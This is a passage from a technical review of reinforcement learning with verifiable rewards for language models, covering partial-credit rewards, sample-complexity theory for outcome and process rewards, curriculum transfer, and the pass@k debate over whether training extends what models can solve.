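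Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for when neural networks first memorise their training examples and only much later start to generalise. The rise may be less mysterious than the term suggests. In the two-output calculation, a policy that starts at 0.01 per cent follows the same rule throughout, yet spends 99 per cent of the wait below 1 per cent. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) also explains the plateau and the jump with a single account of the training dynamics.

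When researchers measure success on single problems, part of the suddenness can come from sampling. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a mathematics problem as solved if at least one of 64 rollouts was correct. In one of their short training runs, 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. Many of those problems probably had a low and fairly steady success rate, so some batches of rollouts included a correct answer and others did not. The Manufactoria result is different because the success rate on a whole family of problems rose to nearly 100 per cent and stayed high.

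### How near misses lead to the target

Partial credit reinforces outputs that the policy does sample, which can make the target more likely before it has ever appeared. Suppose a correct program depends on three independent choices, and the policy makes each one correctly one time in a hundred, so all three are right once in a million rollouts. With an all-or-nothing reward and 768 rollouts per step, the first success would take about 1,300 steps on average. If each correct choice earns a third of the reward, about 23 rollouts per step earn something, and training can raise the probability of each choice separately. Once each choice is right half the time, one rollout in eight is completely correct.

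This depends on the near misses and the target sharing something inside the model. In the earlier policy with a separate logit for every output, rewarding a near miss would not make the target more likely. But a language model builds its replies from shared pieces. The faulty program for BRRR already has the right number of states and most of the right routes, so training that makes those parts more likely also makes the correct program more likely.

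The tests would reward the faulty program for those parts if it runs. It correctly rejects every tape without BRRR and accepts every tape that begins with BRRR. It fails only on tapes where BRRR comes later, and a program that handles some of these correctly passes more tests. So the score rises through a series of small changes, each likely enough to appear in a batch.

The same partial credit for near misses becomes a problem later. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes every test and the other fifteen are split evenly between scores of 90, 75 and 60 per cent. If the code divides by the group's standard deviation, the complete solution gets an advantage of about 1.8 and the five programs at 90 per cent get about 1.0 each, so most of the upward push goes to programs that are still wrong. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the complete solution gets 3.9 and every other program gets about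 −0.3.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attraction in policies whose outputs share features, assuming exact gradients. They prove that outputs with a middling reward can draw in so much probability that training stalls around them for an arbitrarily long time, even though better outputs exist. Giving such outputs a low reward can therefore speed up learning. In their experiments with checkable answers, partial credit did harm when the starting policy was noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones.

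After the Manufactoria warm-up, a policy is in roughly this position, producing many near misses and very few complete solutions. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward at that point means near misses are no longer rewarded. Using that reward from the start would remove the only training signal, so the order of the two stages matters.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. They saved successful programs and added up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle, which made the jump happen earlier but slowed convergence afterward. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. On an easier Manufactoria family, where the starting model occasionally succeeded, a warm-up of 100 steps made learning faster and steadier than the all-or-nothing reward alone.

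### When partial credit leads nowhere

The warm-up did not work on every family. In the PREPEND family, the task is to put a given sequence, such as BR, at the front of the tape. The test score rose slightly and levelled off, while complete solutions stayed at zero. Painters add symbols only at the end, so a program must work indirectly. It can paint a yellow marker followed by BR, move the original symbols one by one from the front to the back, and remove the marker when it reaches the front. A program that carries out only half of this method produces the wrong tape for almost every input. A program that just paints BR at the end gets the empty tape right, but it is no closer to having the loop that a complete solution needs. This is probably why the tests gave so little guidance.

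On ordinary programming problems, rewarding the share of tests passed can steer training in the wrong direction. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with an all-or-nothing one on two standard problem sets. Their main model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 40.6 per cent correct on the first attempt with the all-or-nothing reward and 40.9 with the share of tests passed. A schedule like that of Sun and colleagues, with partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps, also gave 40.6. With 16 attempts per problem, the scores were 57.6 per cent for the all-or-nothing reward, 55.6 for the share of tests passed and 57.8 for the schedule.

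To find out why, the researchers took 392 problems on which every rollout in a group had failed, and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model. They then applied one update based on partial credit, which on average barely raised the probability of the correct program. Within a group, some attempts raised that probability and others lowered it, and the effects largely cancelled.

One problem was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied everything together and divided by each number in turn passed 84 per cent of the tests before the numbers became too large and it ran out of time. A program with a sounder approach but a logical error scored lower, so partial credit favoured the approach that could never pass every test. Li and colleagues used another language model to sort the failures and found the same pattern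 in 57.4 per cent of the 392 problems, where at least one dead-end program had a positive advantage while a program that needed only a small repair had a negative one. The sorting depends on that model's judgement, but the measured updates support the same conclusion.

Some scores for intermediate steps don't help when every attempt fails, because they are based on the final outcome. One common method stops a solution at some point, lets the model finish it several times, and scores a step by how much it raises the success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried this on a path-finding task that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. Every continuation failed, before and after every step, so every step scored zero. The AIME milestones avoided this because the researchers had written knowledge of the solution into them.

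Prakash and Buvanesh also let stronger models finish the partial solutions. These models solved the task about 65 and 85 per cent of the time, and they gave non-zero scores to at least half of the steps. The smaller model still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect the stronger models could recover from positions that the smaller one could not use, so a high score was a poor guide to what would help the smaller model.

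Failed attempts may offer some guidance even without a usable measure of closeness. Zhu and colleagues noticed that failed attempts on problems the model would soon solve had relatively more uncertainty in their opening part, where the model was still choosing among several continuations. In groups with no success, their method penalises such attempts more heavily, on the theory that the policy is easiest to redirect there. The method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 6.6 on the 2025 AIME. The penalties give training a direction when every reward is zero, but they do not depend on how close an attempt came to the answer.

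Easier problems can provide the intermediate steps that the reward lacks. In Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding task, the model must find which of ten branches, each with ten nodes, leads to a given end. When they mixed in graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned both versions from an all-or-nothing reward. Graphs with two branches did not help, because the model often learned to check two branches and then answer. Graphs with branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. Mixing all the sizes worked, which is useful when the right difficulty isn't known in advance.

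Sun and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they replaced the warm-up with easier Manufactoria families. The model mastered the HAS family after training on basic puzzles and then on pattern-matching puzzles. When the second stage instead used puzzles about comparing binary numbers, which are about as hard for language models, success on HAS remained low. Pattern matching and HAS both require a program that tracks a partial match, while comparing numbers does not.

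## A linear language model with provable limits

Training on some problems can help with others, as it did on the factory puzzles, so a correct answer can become more likely without ever appearing in a rollout. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a language model that allows this transfer but is simple enough for proofs. The paper works out how many scored attempts training needs and shows that, in the worst case, transfer doesn't help the prompts that need it most.

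### One weight vector for all prompts

Every reply in the model has exactly N tokens from a vocabulary of k. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, a fixed function φ turns each candidate for the next token into a vector of features with length at most 1. The candidate's score is the inner product of this vector with a weight vector w, and a softmax turns the k scores into probabilities:

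p_w(y_i | x, y₁…y_{i−1}) ∝ exp(⟨w, φ(x, y₁…y_i)⟩)

In a real language model, a deep network computes the features and a linear last layer scores them. In the linear model, training adjusts only w, and the features stay fixed.

Each prompt x has one correct answer, y*(x), which earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0. There must also be a weight vector w* of length 1 that, at every position of every correct answer, scores the correct next token higher than any alternative by a margin of at least γ, given the correct tokens before it.

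So a good solution exists for training to find. If we multiply w* by R, the chance that a reply contains any mistake is at most Nk·e^(−Rγ). With N = 20, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, this bound is about 1 per cent when R is 99.

Because all prompts share w, an update on one prompt changes the scores on every other prompt with overlapping features. This could not happen in the earlier calculation, where each output had a separate logit. Because of this sharing, about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples are enough for supervised training to reach an average error of ε, up to logarithmic factors, however many different prompts there are. With a suitable learning rate, the number of examples hardly depends on N either.

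### Rewards as occasional labels

In reward training, a sampling policy q samples a reply y to each prompt x. If the reply is correct, w moves along ∇log p_w(y|x); otherwise, w stays the same. The update uses no baseline or KL penalty. The sampling policy can differ from the policy being trained. In the simplest version, q uses the reference model half the time and picks tokens uniformly at random the other half.

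An update happens only when the reply equals y*(x), so it is exactly the step that supervised training would take on that answer. Reward training is therefore supervised training in which the label for x arrives with probability q(y*(x)|x). Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu adapt the supervised bound accordingly. Averaged over T updates and all prompts, the quantity

q(y*(x)|x)·(1 − p_w(y*(x)|x))

is at most about 1/(γ²T), again up to logarithms. For prompts whose correct answer has probability at least α under q, dividing by α gives a bound on the error itself. If such prompts make up most of the data, the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows as 1/(αγ²ε). At α = 1/1,000, training needs about a thousand times as many attempts as it would need labelled examples. This is the same dependence as the 1/p₀ escape time in the two-output calculation, but here it comes entirely from waiting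 for successes.

The bound requires q to keep giving the answer a probability of at least α throughout training. Sampling half the time from a fixed reference model guarantees this, but sampling only from the policy being trained does not. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a single prompt for which the reference model gives the best replies a total probability of at least one in six. Training on exact gradients still makes those replies exponentially unlikely before the policy recovers, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

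The expected reward rises throughout, because fairly good replies gain probability at the expense of the best ones, as in the earlier examples of competition between outputs. Huang and colleagues also prove that repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy remedies the problem for softmax models over fixed features. This keeps the model from losing answers it already produces, but the amount of training needed depends on how likely the best replies were at the start, so rare ones are still hard to find.

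Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a weaker guarantee for training on the policy's own samples. The chance that a random test prompt is one the trained model will almost certainly answer correctly is at least the reference model's average success rate, minus a small allowance. If that rate is 60 per cent, the guarantee covers a little under 60 per cent of prompts and does not identify which ones.

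### The likelihood quantile

To bound the error over all prompts, we need to know how many have a very small α, which the likelihood quantile Q(ε) describes. Q(ε) is the largest α (strictly, the supremum) for which at most a fraction ε of prompts have a correct answer with probability α or less. The correct answer therefore has probability at least Q(ε) for all but the hardest fraction ε of prompts.

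If N = 20 and k = 10, there are 10²⁰ possible replies. Suppose the reference model gives the correct reply a probability of 0.1 on 90 per cent of prompts, 0.001 on 8 per cent, and 10⁻²⁰ on the remaining 2 per cent, where it does no better than random guessing.

| Target error ε | Likelihood quantile Q(ε) | Average attempts per success, 1/Q(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
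| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The hopeless prompts make up 2 per cent of the total, so training can ignore them if the target is 5 per cent but not if it is 1 per cent.

The most economical version of the method lets the current policy answer first. Only if that answer is wrong does it draw up to about 1/Q(ε) more replies from the mixture of reference model and random guessing. The shared weights limit how many mistakes the policy makes on the prompts it can learn, so the total number of reward queries, meaning replies that the reward function scores, is about

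(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε)/γ²

With γ = 0.1 and a target of 5 per cent, that is roughly 100,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a target of 1 per cent it is 10²², which would take about 300 million years at a million queries per second. Random guessing caps the effect of 1/Q(ε) at k^N, but that cap helps little here.

### Checking each token

Now suppose a process reward indicates, after every token, whether the reply so far matches the beginning of the correct answer. The learner can try tokens at the first position until one is right, keep it, and move on to the second. This takes on the order of Nk queries instead of k^N, or about 200 instead of 10²⁰ in the example.

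The actual procedure draws tokens with replacement, so it needs extra draws to allow for repeats. Its formula allows up to 80 draws at each of the 20 positions, or 1,600 for the whole reply, which gives at least a 63 per cent chance of getting every token right.

The token-level likelihood quantile uses the probability of the answer's least likely token, given a correct beginning, instead of the probability of the whole answer. For random guessing, the quantile is 1/k regardless of length. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half produces a correct 20-token answer about once in a million attempts, but its token-level quantile is 0.5, and with the process reward it needs only about 40 queries per answer. Over all prompts, the number of queries is about (N/Q_TL(ε) + 1/ε)/γ², where Q_TL is the token-level quantile and N/Q_TL(ε) never needs to exceed Nk.

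This process reward is far more informative than any developers are likely to have, because it compares each token with the one correct answer. Anyone with access to it could recover that answer without a language model. Real process rewards usually come from a fallible network that estimates whether a step is sound. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently.

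Part of the saving comes from the ability to return to a correct prefix and try a different next token. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates this ability in a task with a hidden path. On the path, the model gives the correct next token a slightly higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, it samples uniformly at random, so its outputs provide no further information about the path.

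Suppose there are ten tokens and 20 steps, and the correct token has a probability of one half at each step on the path. Rege's bound implies that a learner that always starts from the first step needs at least 175,000 rollouts to distinguish reliably between two models that differ only at the last step. A learner that can return to any partial sequence it has already built can sample the next token repeatedly and keep the most common one. It recovers the whole path with 95 per cent probability from 1,660 single-token samples.

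That search uses no reward because the model's mild preference is enough. Rege proves a similar exponential gap for fine-tuning with an outcome reward and a KL penalty. So some of the inefficiency of outcome rewards comes from starting every rollout at the first token, and training code can avoid that inefficiency by restarting from partial answers.

### Why failures teach so little

The upper bounds describe particular methods, but no other method that relies on outcome rewards can guarantee fewer queries, up to logarithmic factors. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove this by constructing a set of prompts on which all such methods require many queries.

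Each prompt has its own features, orthogonal to those of every other prompt, except for one shared feature that handles padding at the end of short answers. Learning the answer to one prompt therefore leaves the scores for other prompts' answers unchanged. For the hard prompts, the correct answer is drawn uniformly from all k^N sequences, and the reference model also guesses uniformly.

A wrong guess on such a prompt eliminates one sequence and leaves all the others equally likely. After l different wrong guesses there are k^N − l candidates, so the chance that l guesses all fail is

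(k^N − l)/k^N

With 10²⁰ candidate sequences, a billion failures eliminate one in a hundred billion of them. Under the process reward, a wrong first token eliminates all 10¹⁹ sequences that begin with it.

The margin γ determines how many unrelated prompts of this kind can exist. The vector w* has length 1 and needs a component of size γ for each independent choice of token, so it allows about 1/γ² choices. With γ = 0.04 that is 625, and the construction uses a quarter of them for the hard prompts, enough for about eight answers of 20 tokens. The learner has to guess each answer separately, like a password. Baselines, clipping or a different optimiser cannot help, because the bound is on the number of guesses, whatever the learner does with them.

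Another theorem shows that with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples before reward training, no pre-training method can guarantee a likelihood quantile above k^(−N). With substantially more, ordinary supervised training already achieves an error of about ε. In the worst case, there is therefore no useful range of sample sizes in which pre-training falls short but outcome rewards can efficiently make up the difference.

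The example behind this theorem is rather artificial. Each correct answer is either token 1 repeated N times or token 2 repeated N times, so a learner who knew this would need at most two guesses. But the features ignore all earlier tokens, so the model cannot pick one of the two at random and then keep repeating it. For any w, at least one of the two answers has probability k^(−N) or less. The theorem is therefore about what this kind of model can represent. Unlike the password construction, it does not show that finding the answer requires an enormous search.

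### A simulation with 32 kinds of prompt

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also simulated the model with 32 kinds of prompt, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and answers of 128 tokens. They trained it on correct answers for 1,000 steps to obtain a reference model, then applied 4,000 steps of reward training on the policy's own samples, in batches of 1,024.

After the supervised stage, the correct answer had a probability below 10⁻¹² for four of the 32 kinds of prompt. The average for these four stayed at practically zero under the outcome reward, while kinds with a higher starting probability improved. The average for the four rose under the process reward. Overall test error levelled off with the outcome reward but kept falling with the process reward.

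The sampling arithmetic makes the first result almost inevitable. At one rollout per prompt, the whole run has about 4.1 million rollouts, of which about 512,000 are for the four hard kinds of prompt. If each of those succeeds with probability below 10⁻¹², the expected number of successes is less than one in a million such runs. These kinds make up an eighth of all prompts, so the error could not fall below 12.5 per cent without solving some of them.

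Only transfer from the other prompts could have changed this, and the simulation limited that transfer. Prompts of different kinds had nearly perpendicular vectors, so half of the 2,048 weights were almost entirely specific to one kind. All prompts shared the other half, which recorded which token tends to follow which. These shared weights were not enough to change the result for the hard prompts, but the result could differ in a task whose prompts have more in common.

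Learning from the process reward was easier than it looks from the figure of 10⁻¹². If that probability is spread evenly over 128 tokens, it is about 0.81 per token, so a typical rollout would earn credit for several tokens before its first mistake.

### Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems

To look for the same barrier in a real model, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B-Base with the post-trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They generated 64 solutions per problem and estimated the correct answer's probability by the share that were correct. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over much of the range. For small enough ε, the estimated quantile was zero for both models, which they take as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support.

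That conclusion is stronger than 64 samples can support. At 95 per cent confidence, 64 failures only rule out success rates above about 4.6 per cent. A single problem with 64 failures is also enough to make the estimated quantile zero at small ε. The two models might have failed on different problems.

The sampling settings make low probabilities even harder to detect, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and truncated the distribution twice, to the 50 most likely tokens and to the most likely tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability.

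The comparison isn't a clean test of outcome rewards either. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen's developers trained the 8B model first on replies from larger models and then to match a larger model's token probabilities on its own replies. Replies from a larger model can contain solutions that the small one would almost never sample. The Math500 result is compatible with the theory, but it is weak evidence on whether outcome rewards alone could have reached the unsolved problems.

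### What a real network might exploit

The password construction is a worst case that depends on prompts having nothing useful in common. Arithmetic problems, by contrast, all share the same rule for carrying a digit. The theory also leaves out that a real network changes its features during training, so prompts that start out unrelated inside the network can become related. When shared structure doesn't help, real models can fail much as the theory predicts, as happened with the suppressed copies that Clay and colleagues trained on the film quotation.

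Having several correct answers helps too. If two of the ten tokens were acceptable at each of 20 positions, about a million replies would be correct instead of one. Random guessing would then take about 10¹⁴ attempts, which is a million times fewer but still far too many.

Steps that recur across problems can help much more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable problems can bring long ones within reach by making each step more reliable. If such practice raises the success rate of each of 20 steps from 50 to 80 per cent, the model goes from solving the long problem about once in a million attempts to once in 87, even though training never rewarded a solution to it.

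*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that such transfer can happen under an outcome reward. The model, a simple one-layer transformer, is given two chains of n points and a starting point on one of them, and must find the end of that chain. It names one point at a time and is rewarded only if it stops at the correct end. It learns to follow the chain in time that grows roughly as n² if enough training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

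This task has a different obstacle from the password construction. There are only two ends, so even aimless wandering earns the reward about half the time, and on long chains success has almost nothing to do with following the chain correctly. The connection is much stronger on short chains, and the rule learned there works on long ones because the same weights choose every step.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on systems of arithmetic equations and tested on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on that difficulty gave 52.9 per cent accuracy, while a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2 per cent. A mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6 per cent, even though it contained no problem as hard as those in the test. The model must have carried over what it learned on easier problems, although training on very easy problems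 alone did not work. A bound based only on the starting probability of each hard answer would not account for this transfer.

The spacing of difficulties also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* analyses a small transformer that can already carry out single operations and must learn to chain them. If each level of difficulty is only a constant factor longer than the one before, progress on one level makes the next learnable before training stalls. Large gaps lead to long plateaus. In the paper's multiplication experiments, models trained on numbers of widely spaced lengths went for long periods without progress on the longer numbers, and sometimes never made any.

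*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that, in a model of tree-shaped problems, gradually increasing the depth of reasoning can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. One of its schedules rewards partial solutions, cut off at a depth that increases with each stage. This provides some of the intermediate feedback of a process reward, but it still requires knowing what a correct partial solution looks like.

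## Correct answers gained and lost by reasoning models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found very few problems that models could solve after reward training but not before. Such problems should appear if practice on some problems can put others within reach. They compared open models before and after training on checkable answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and often overtook them.

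In one of their own runs, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics for 450 steps. Pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. Another trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the starting model solved the same 19 and four more. They conclude that a trained model's reasoning stays within the limits of its starting model. However, when they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 on Math500 than the starting model.

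### What 8,192 samples can detect

In the February 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues made the comparison with more samples, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem. They mainly studied ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers started from a model that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They then gave it unusually long reward training with a KL penalty, but periodically reset the reference model.

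A correct answer belongs to a model's "empirical support" if the model gives it a probability above a small threshold ε. An answer is kept if its probability exceeds ε both before and after training, gained if it does so only after, and lost if it does so only before. The remaining correct answers do not exceed ε either before or after training.

Wu and colleagues sample k solutions from each model and count a problem as within reach if at least one solution has the right final answer. Whether a problem counts therefore depends on the total probability of all solutions that end in the right answer. They set ε to the largest success probability that is still plausible after k failures, which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ for 8,192 samples.

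| Success probability | Chance of at least one success in 8,192 samples |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99.97% |
| 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 56% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.8% |

The threshold is approximate. At 95 per cent confidence, a batch with a success is compatible with a success probability as low as 6 × 10⁻⁶, so a problem can change category even if that probability stays the same.

The results also depend on the sampler. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, at which a token originally 100 times less likely than the top one becomes about 2,150 times less likely. They also kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95 per cent. Training that samples at a temperature of 1 without truncation can reach solutions that this test would miss.

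### More losses than gains

| Trained model | Most samples per problem | Kept | Gained | Lost | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 8,192 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 8,192 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 4,096 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 4,096 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
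| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 256 | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

If training had changed no probabilities, chance would still move some problems between categories, but it would produce gains and losses equally often. Chance could explain the splits for Phi-4 and OLMo, but ProRL's split of 48 to 175 is far too uneven. OLMo has more gains and losses partly because its sample is smaller, and 256 failures rule out only success rates above about 1.2 per cent.

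The study's best-known figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On AIME 2024, pass@8192 was 93.3 per cent (28 problems) for ProRL's starting model and 83.3 per cent (25 problems) for the first version of ProRL, with three problems lost and none gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, all three changes would be losses one time in eight.

The losses grow during training, which is a clearer sign that they are real. Wu and colleagues followed a training run that used a variant of GRPO and started from the same small model as ProRL. They tested the model on the 675 olympiad-style problems in OlympiadBench, with 256 samples per problem. After 30 steps it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61.

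However, the starting models had solved many more problems than they had missed, so there were more to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8 per cent of the problems its starting model had solved and gained 5.7 per cent of those it had not. For Phi-4, the figures are 0.9 and 3.5 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable either, because most of the solved problems were easy and unlikely to be lost, while the unsolved ones were the hardest. Still, gains look less exceptional as rates than as raw counts.

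The exponential tilt cannot explain the losses, because with a reward of 0 or 1 it raises the success rate on every prompt it covers. It multiplies the probabilities of rare and common correct answers by the same factor, so Wu and colleagues are mistaken in suggesting that it can reduce the total probability of correct answers by neglecting rare ones. Yet in Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent even on the 2,000 training problems.

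The fault must lie in how training approximates the tilt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that losses concentrate on problems the starting model solves so rarely that a group of rollouts doesn't reliably include a success. When a group has no success, the reward does nothing to preserve the rare solution, while updates on other problems change the shared weights.

Wu and colleagues also compared reward training with supervised training on the same set of mathematics problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over six benchmarks, with 256 samples per problem, the reward-trained model gained 48 problems and lost 112, while the supervised model gained 101 and lost 50. Supervised training can teach the model a solution it would not have sampled, so it does not rely on the model finding one by chance.

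### What a gained answer shows

A gained answer may reflect a large rise in a tiny probability. Suppose the starting model fails in all 8,192 samples and the trained model succeeds in 82, or 1 per cent. The probability of success has then grown at least 27-fold, based on the 95 per cent upper confidence limit for the starting model. But the four categories do not distinguish one success from 82, so the totals do not show how many gains involve such a rise.

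Others may be due to chance near the threshold. A problem with a success probability of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ both before and after training has an even chance of being solved at least once in each batch, so it will count as gained a quarter of the time and lost a quarter of the time. All 48 of ProRL's gains could have arisen this way, along with a similar number of its losses.

Wu and colleagues' proof that training cannot raise the probability of a practically unsampled answer above ε does not settle the matter. In the proof, the answer's probability can grow by a factor of at most e^(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate, T the number of tokens in the answer and K the number of updates. With η = 10⁻⁵, 1,000 tokens and 1,000 updates, that factor is nearly 500 million. The proof treats this factor as negligible by letting ε approach zero, but the experiments fix ε at 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, where the bound rules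 nothing out. The proof also does not account for shared weights, through which updates on other outputs can raise an unsampled answer's probability.

Models may also reach correct answers by guessing, especially when few answers are possible. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved every question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so if a model guesses uniformly in one attempt out of 20, it has a 34 per cent chance of producing any given answer within 8,192 attempts.

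Guessing can also create false losses, because reward training makes a model's final answers less varied. On AIME 2024, the entropy of the answers fell from 2.15 for ProRL's starting model to 1.24 for ProRL, which is like going from about 8.6 equally likely answers to 3.5. The starting model may have solved some of the lost problems by luck. Luck can't explain all the losses, because the first version of ProRL gained 16 problems and lost 37 on three sets of programming problems, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

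Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems to see how much guessing mattered. They first removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems as too easy to guess. The starting model solved some of the remaining problems less than 5 per cent of the time. It produced at least one sound solution for five out of six of these, leaving aside one ambiguous case. The trained model did so for four out of six.

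Such checks are fallible. One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The equation is sound, so the answer was not a blind guess, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

Dragoi and colleagues propose complementing pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

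pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1)·Cover@τ dτ

At k = 8,192, half of the weight falls on values of τ below 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is why a single lucky correct answer matters so much. On a set of mathematics tasks unlike those in training, the starting model solved 14.9 per cent of problems in at least a fifth of attempts, and the GRPO-trained model solved 22.7 per cent. A reliability threshold like this better reflects what a user would experience, but it is less useful for studying rare outputs because it excludes correct solutions that appear too rarely to meet the threshold but often enough for training to find and reinforce.

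### New routes to old answers

Counting final answers also misses changes in how a model reaches them. Suppose a starting model solves a problem by algebra in 1 per cent of samples and almost never by a geometric argument. If the trained model uses the geometric argument half the time, the problem counts as kept, although training has made a very rare solution common. A model can also lose nine of its ten methods for solving a problem and still keep the answer.

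Yue and colleagues looked for new reasoning paths by measuring the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the starting model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so lower values mean the starting model predicts a solution better. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the starting model's more typical solutions.

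Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can hide an unlikely step that decides the answer. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million and the rest are unremarkable, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent, even though a sampler would almost never choose it. The test makes a wholesale change of style unlikely, but it can't rule out a few choices that the starting model would hardly ever make.

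Sometimes the choice missing from the starting model's outputs is as trivial as how to open a reply. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that opening Qwen3's replies with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reward training. In such cases, the starting model already had most of the ability it needed but had to begin its reply the right way to use it.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The table covers open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and several started from models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. ProRL's starting model could already solve 498 of the 500 problems in Math500, so training could add at most two. Results from such models are weak evidence of what longer training would do on problems that the starting model can rarely solve.

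### The disagreement with ProRL and the replies of 2026

The ProRL team is more optimistic. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that prolonged training lets the model solve some problems that extensive sampling from the starting model had not solved. They expect this mainly in areas where the starting model is weak. Four of the team's members also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, and the disagreement is narrower than it may seem.

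The ProRL team had reported that training expanded the range of problems its model could solve in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Wu and colleagues found gains there on several tasks, such as colouring a graph with 20 vertices, and losses on others, such as counting animals' legs. But their totals of 48 gains and 175 losses leave out these puzzles.

Wu and colleagues also scored answers differently from ProRL. The ProRL model had been trained on these puzzles and had learned the expected format, but the starting model might write a correct palindrome with spaces between the letters and score zero. They adjusted the prompts and scoring code to accept such answers, and they say this explains why their figures differ from ProRL's. Learning the format is an improvement, but it isn't evidence that a model has found a new solution.

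Two replies criticise the use of pass@k at large k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, because more would give flawed reasoning too many chances to land on the right answer. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes multiple-choice questions for a similar reason. Its trained model stays ahead of the starting model up to 128 attempts on four mathematics benchmarks, but on a test of general reasoning it falls behind from about four attempts onward. The mathematics results show that the starting model need not overtake the trained one within a hundred or so attempts, but they do not show what would happen at 8,192.

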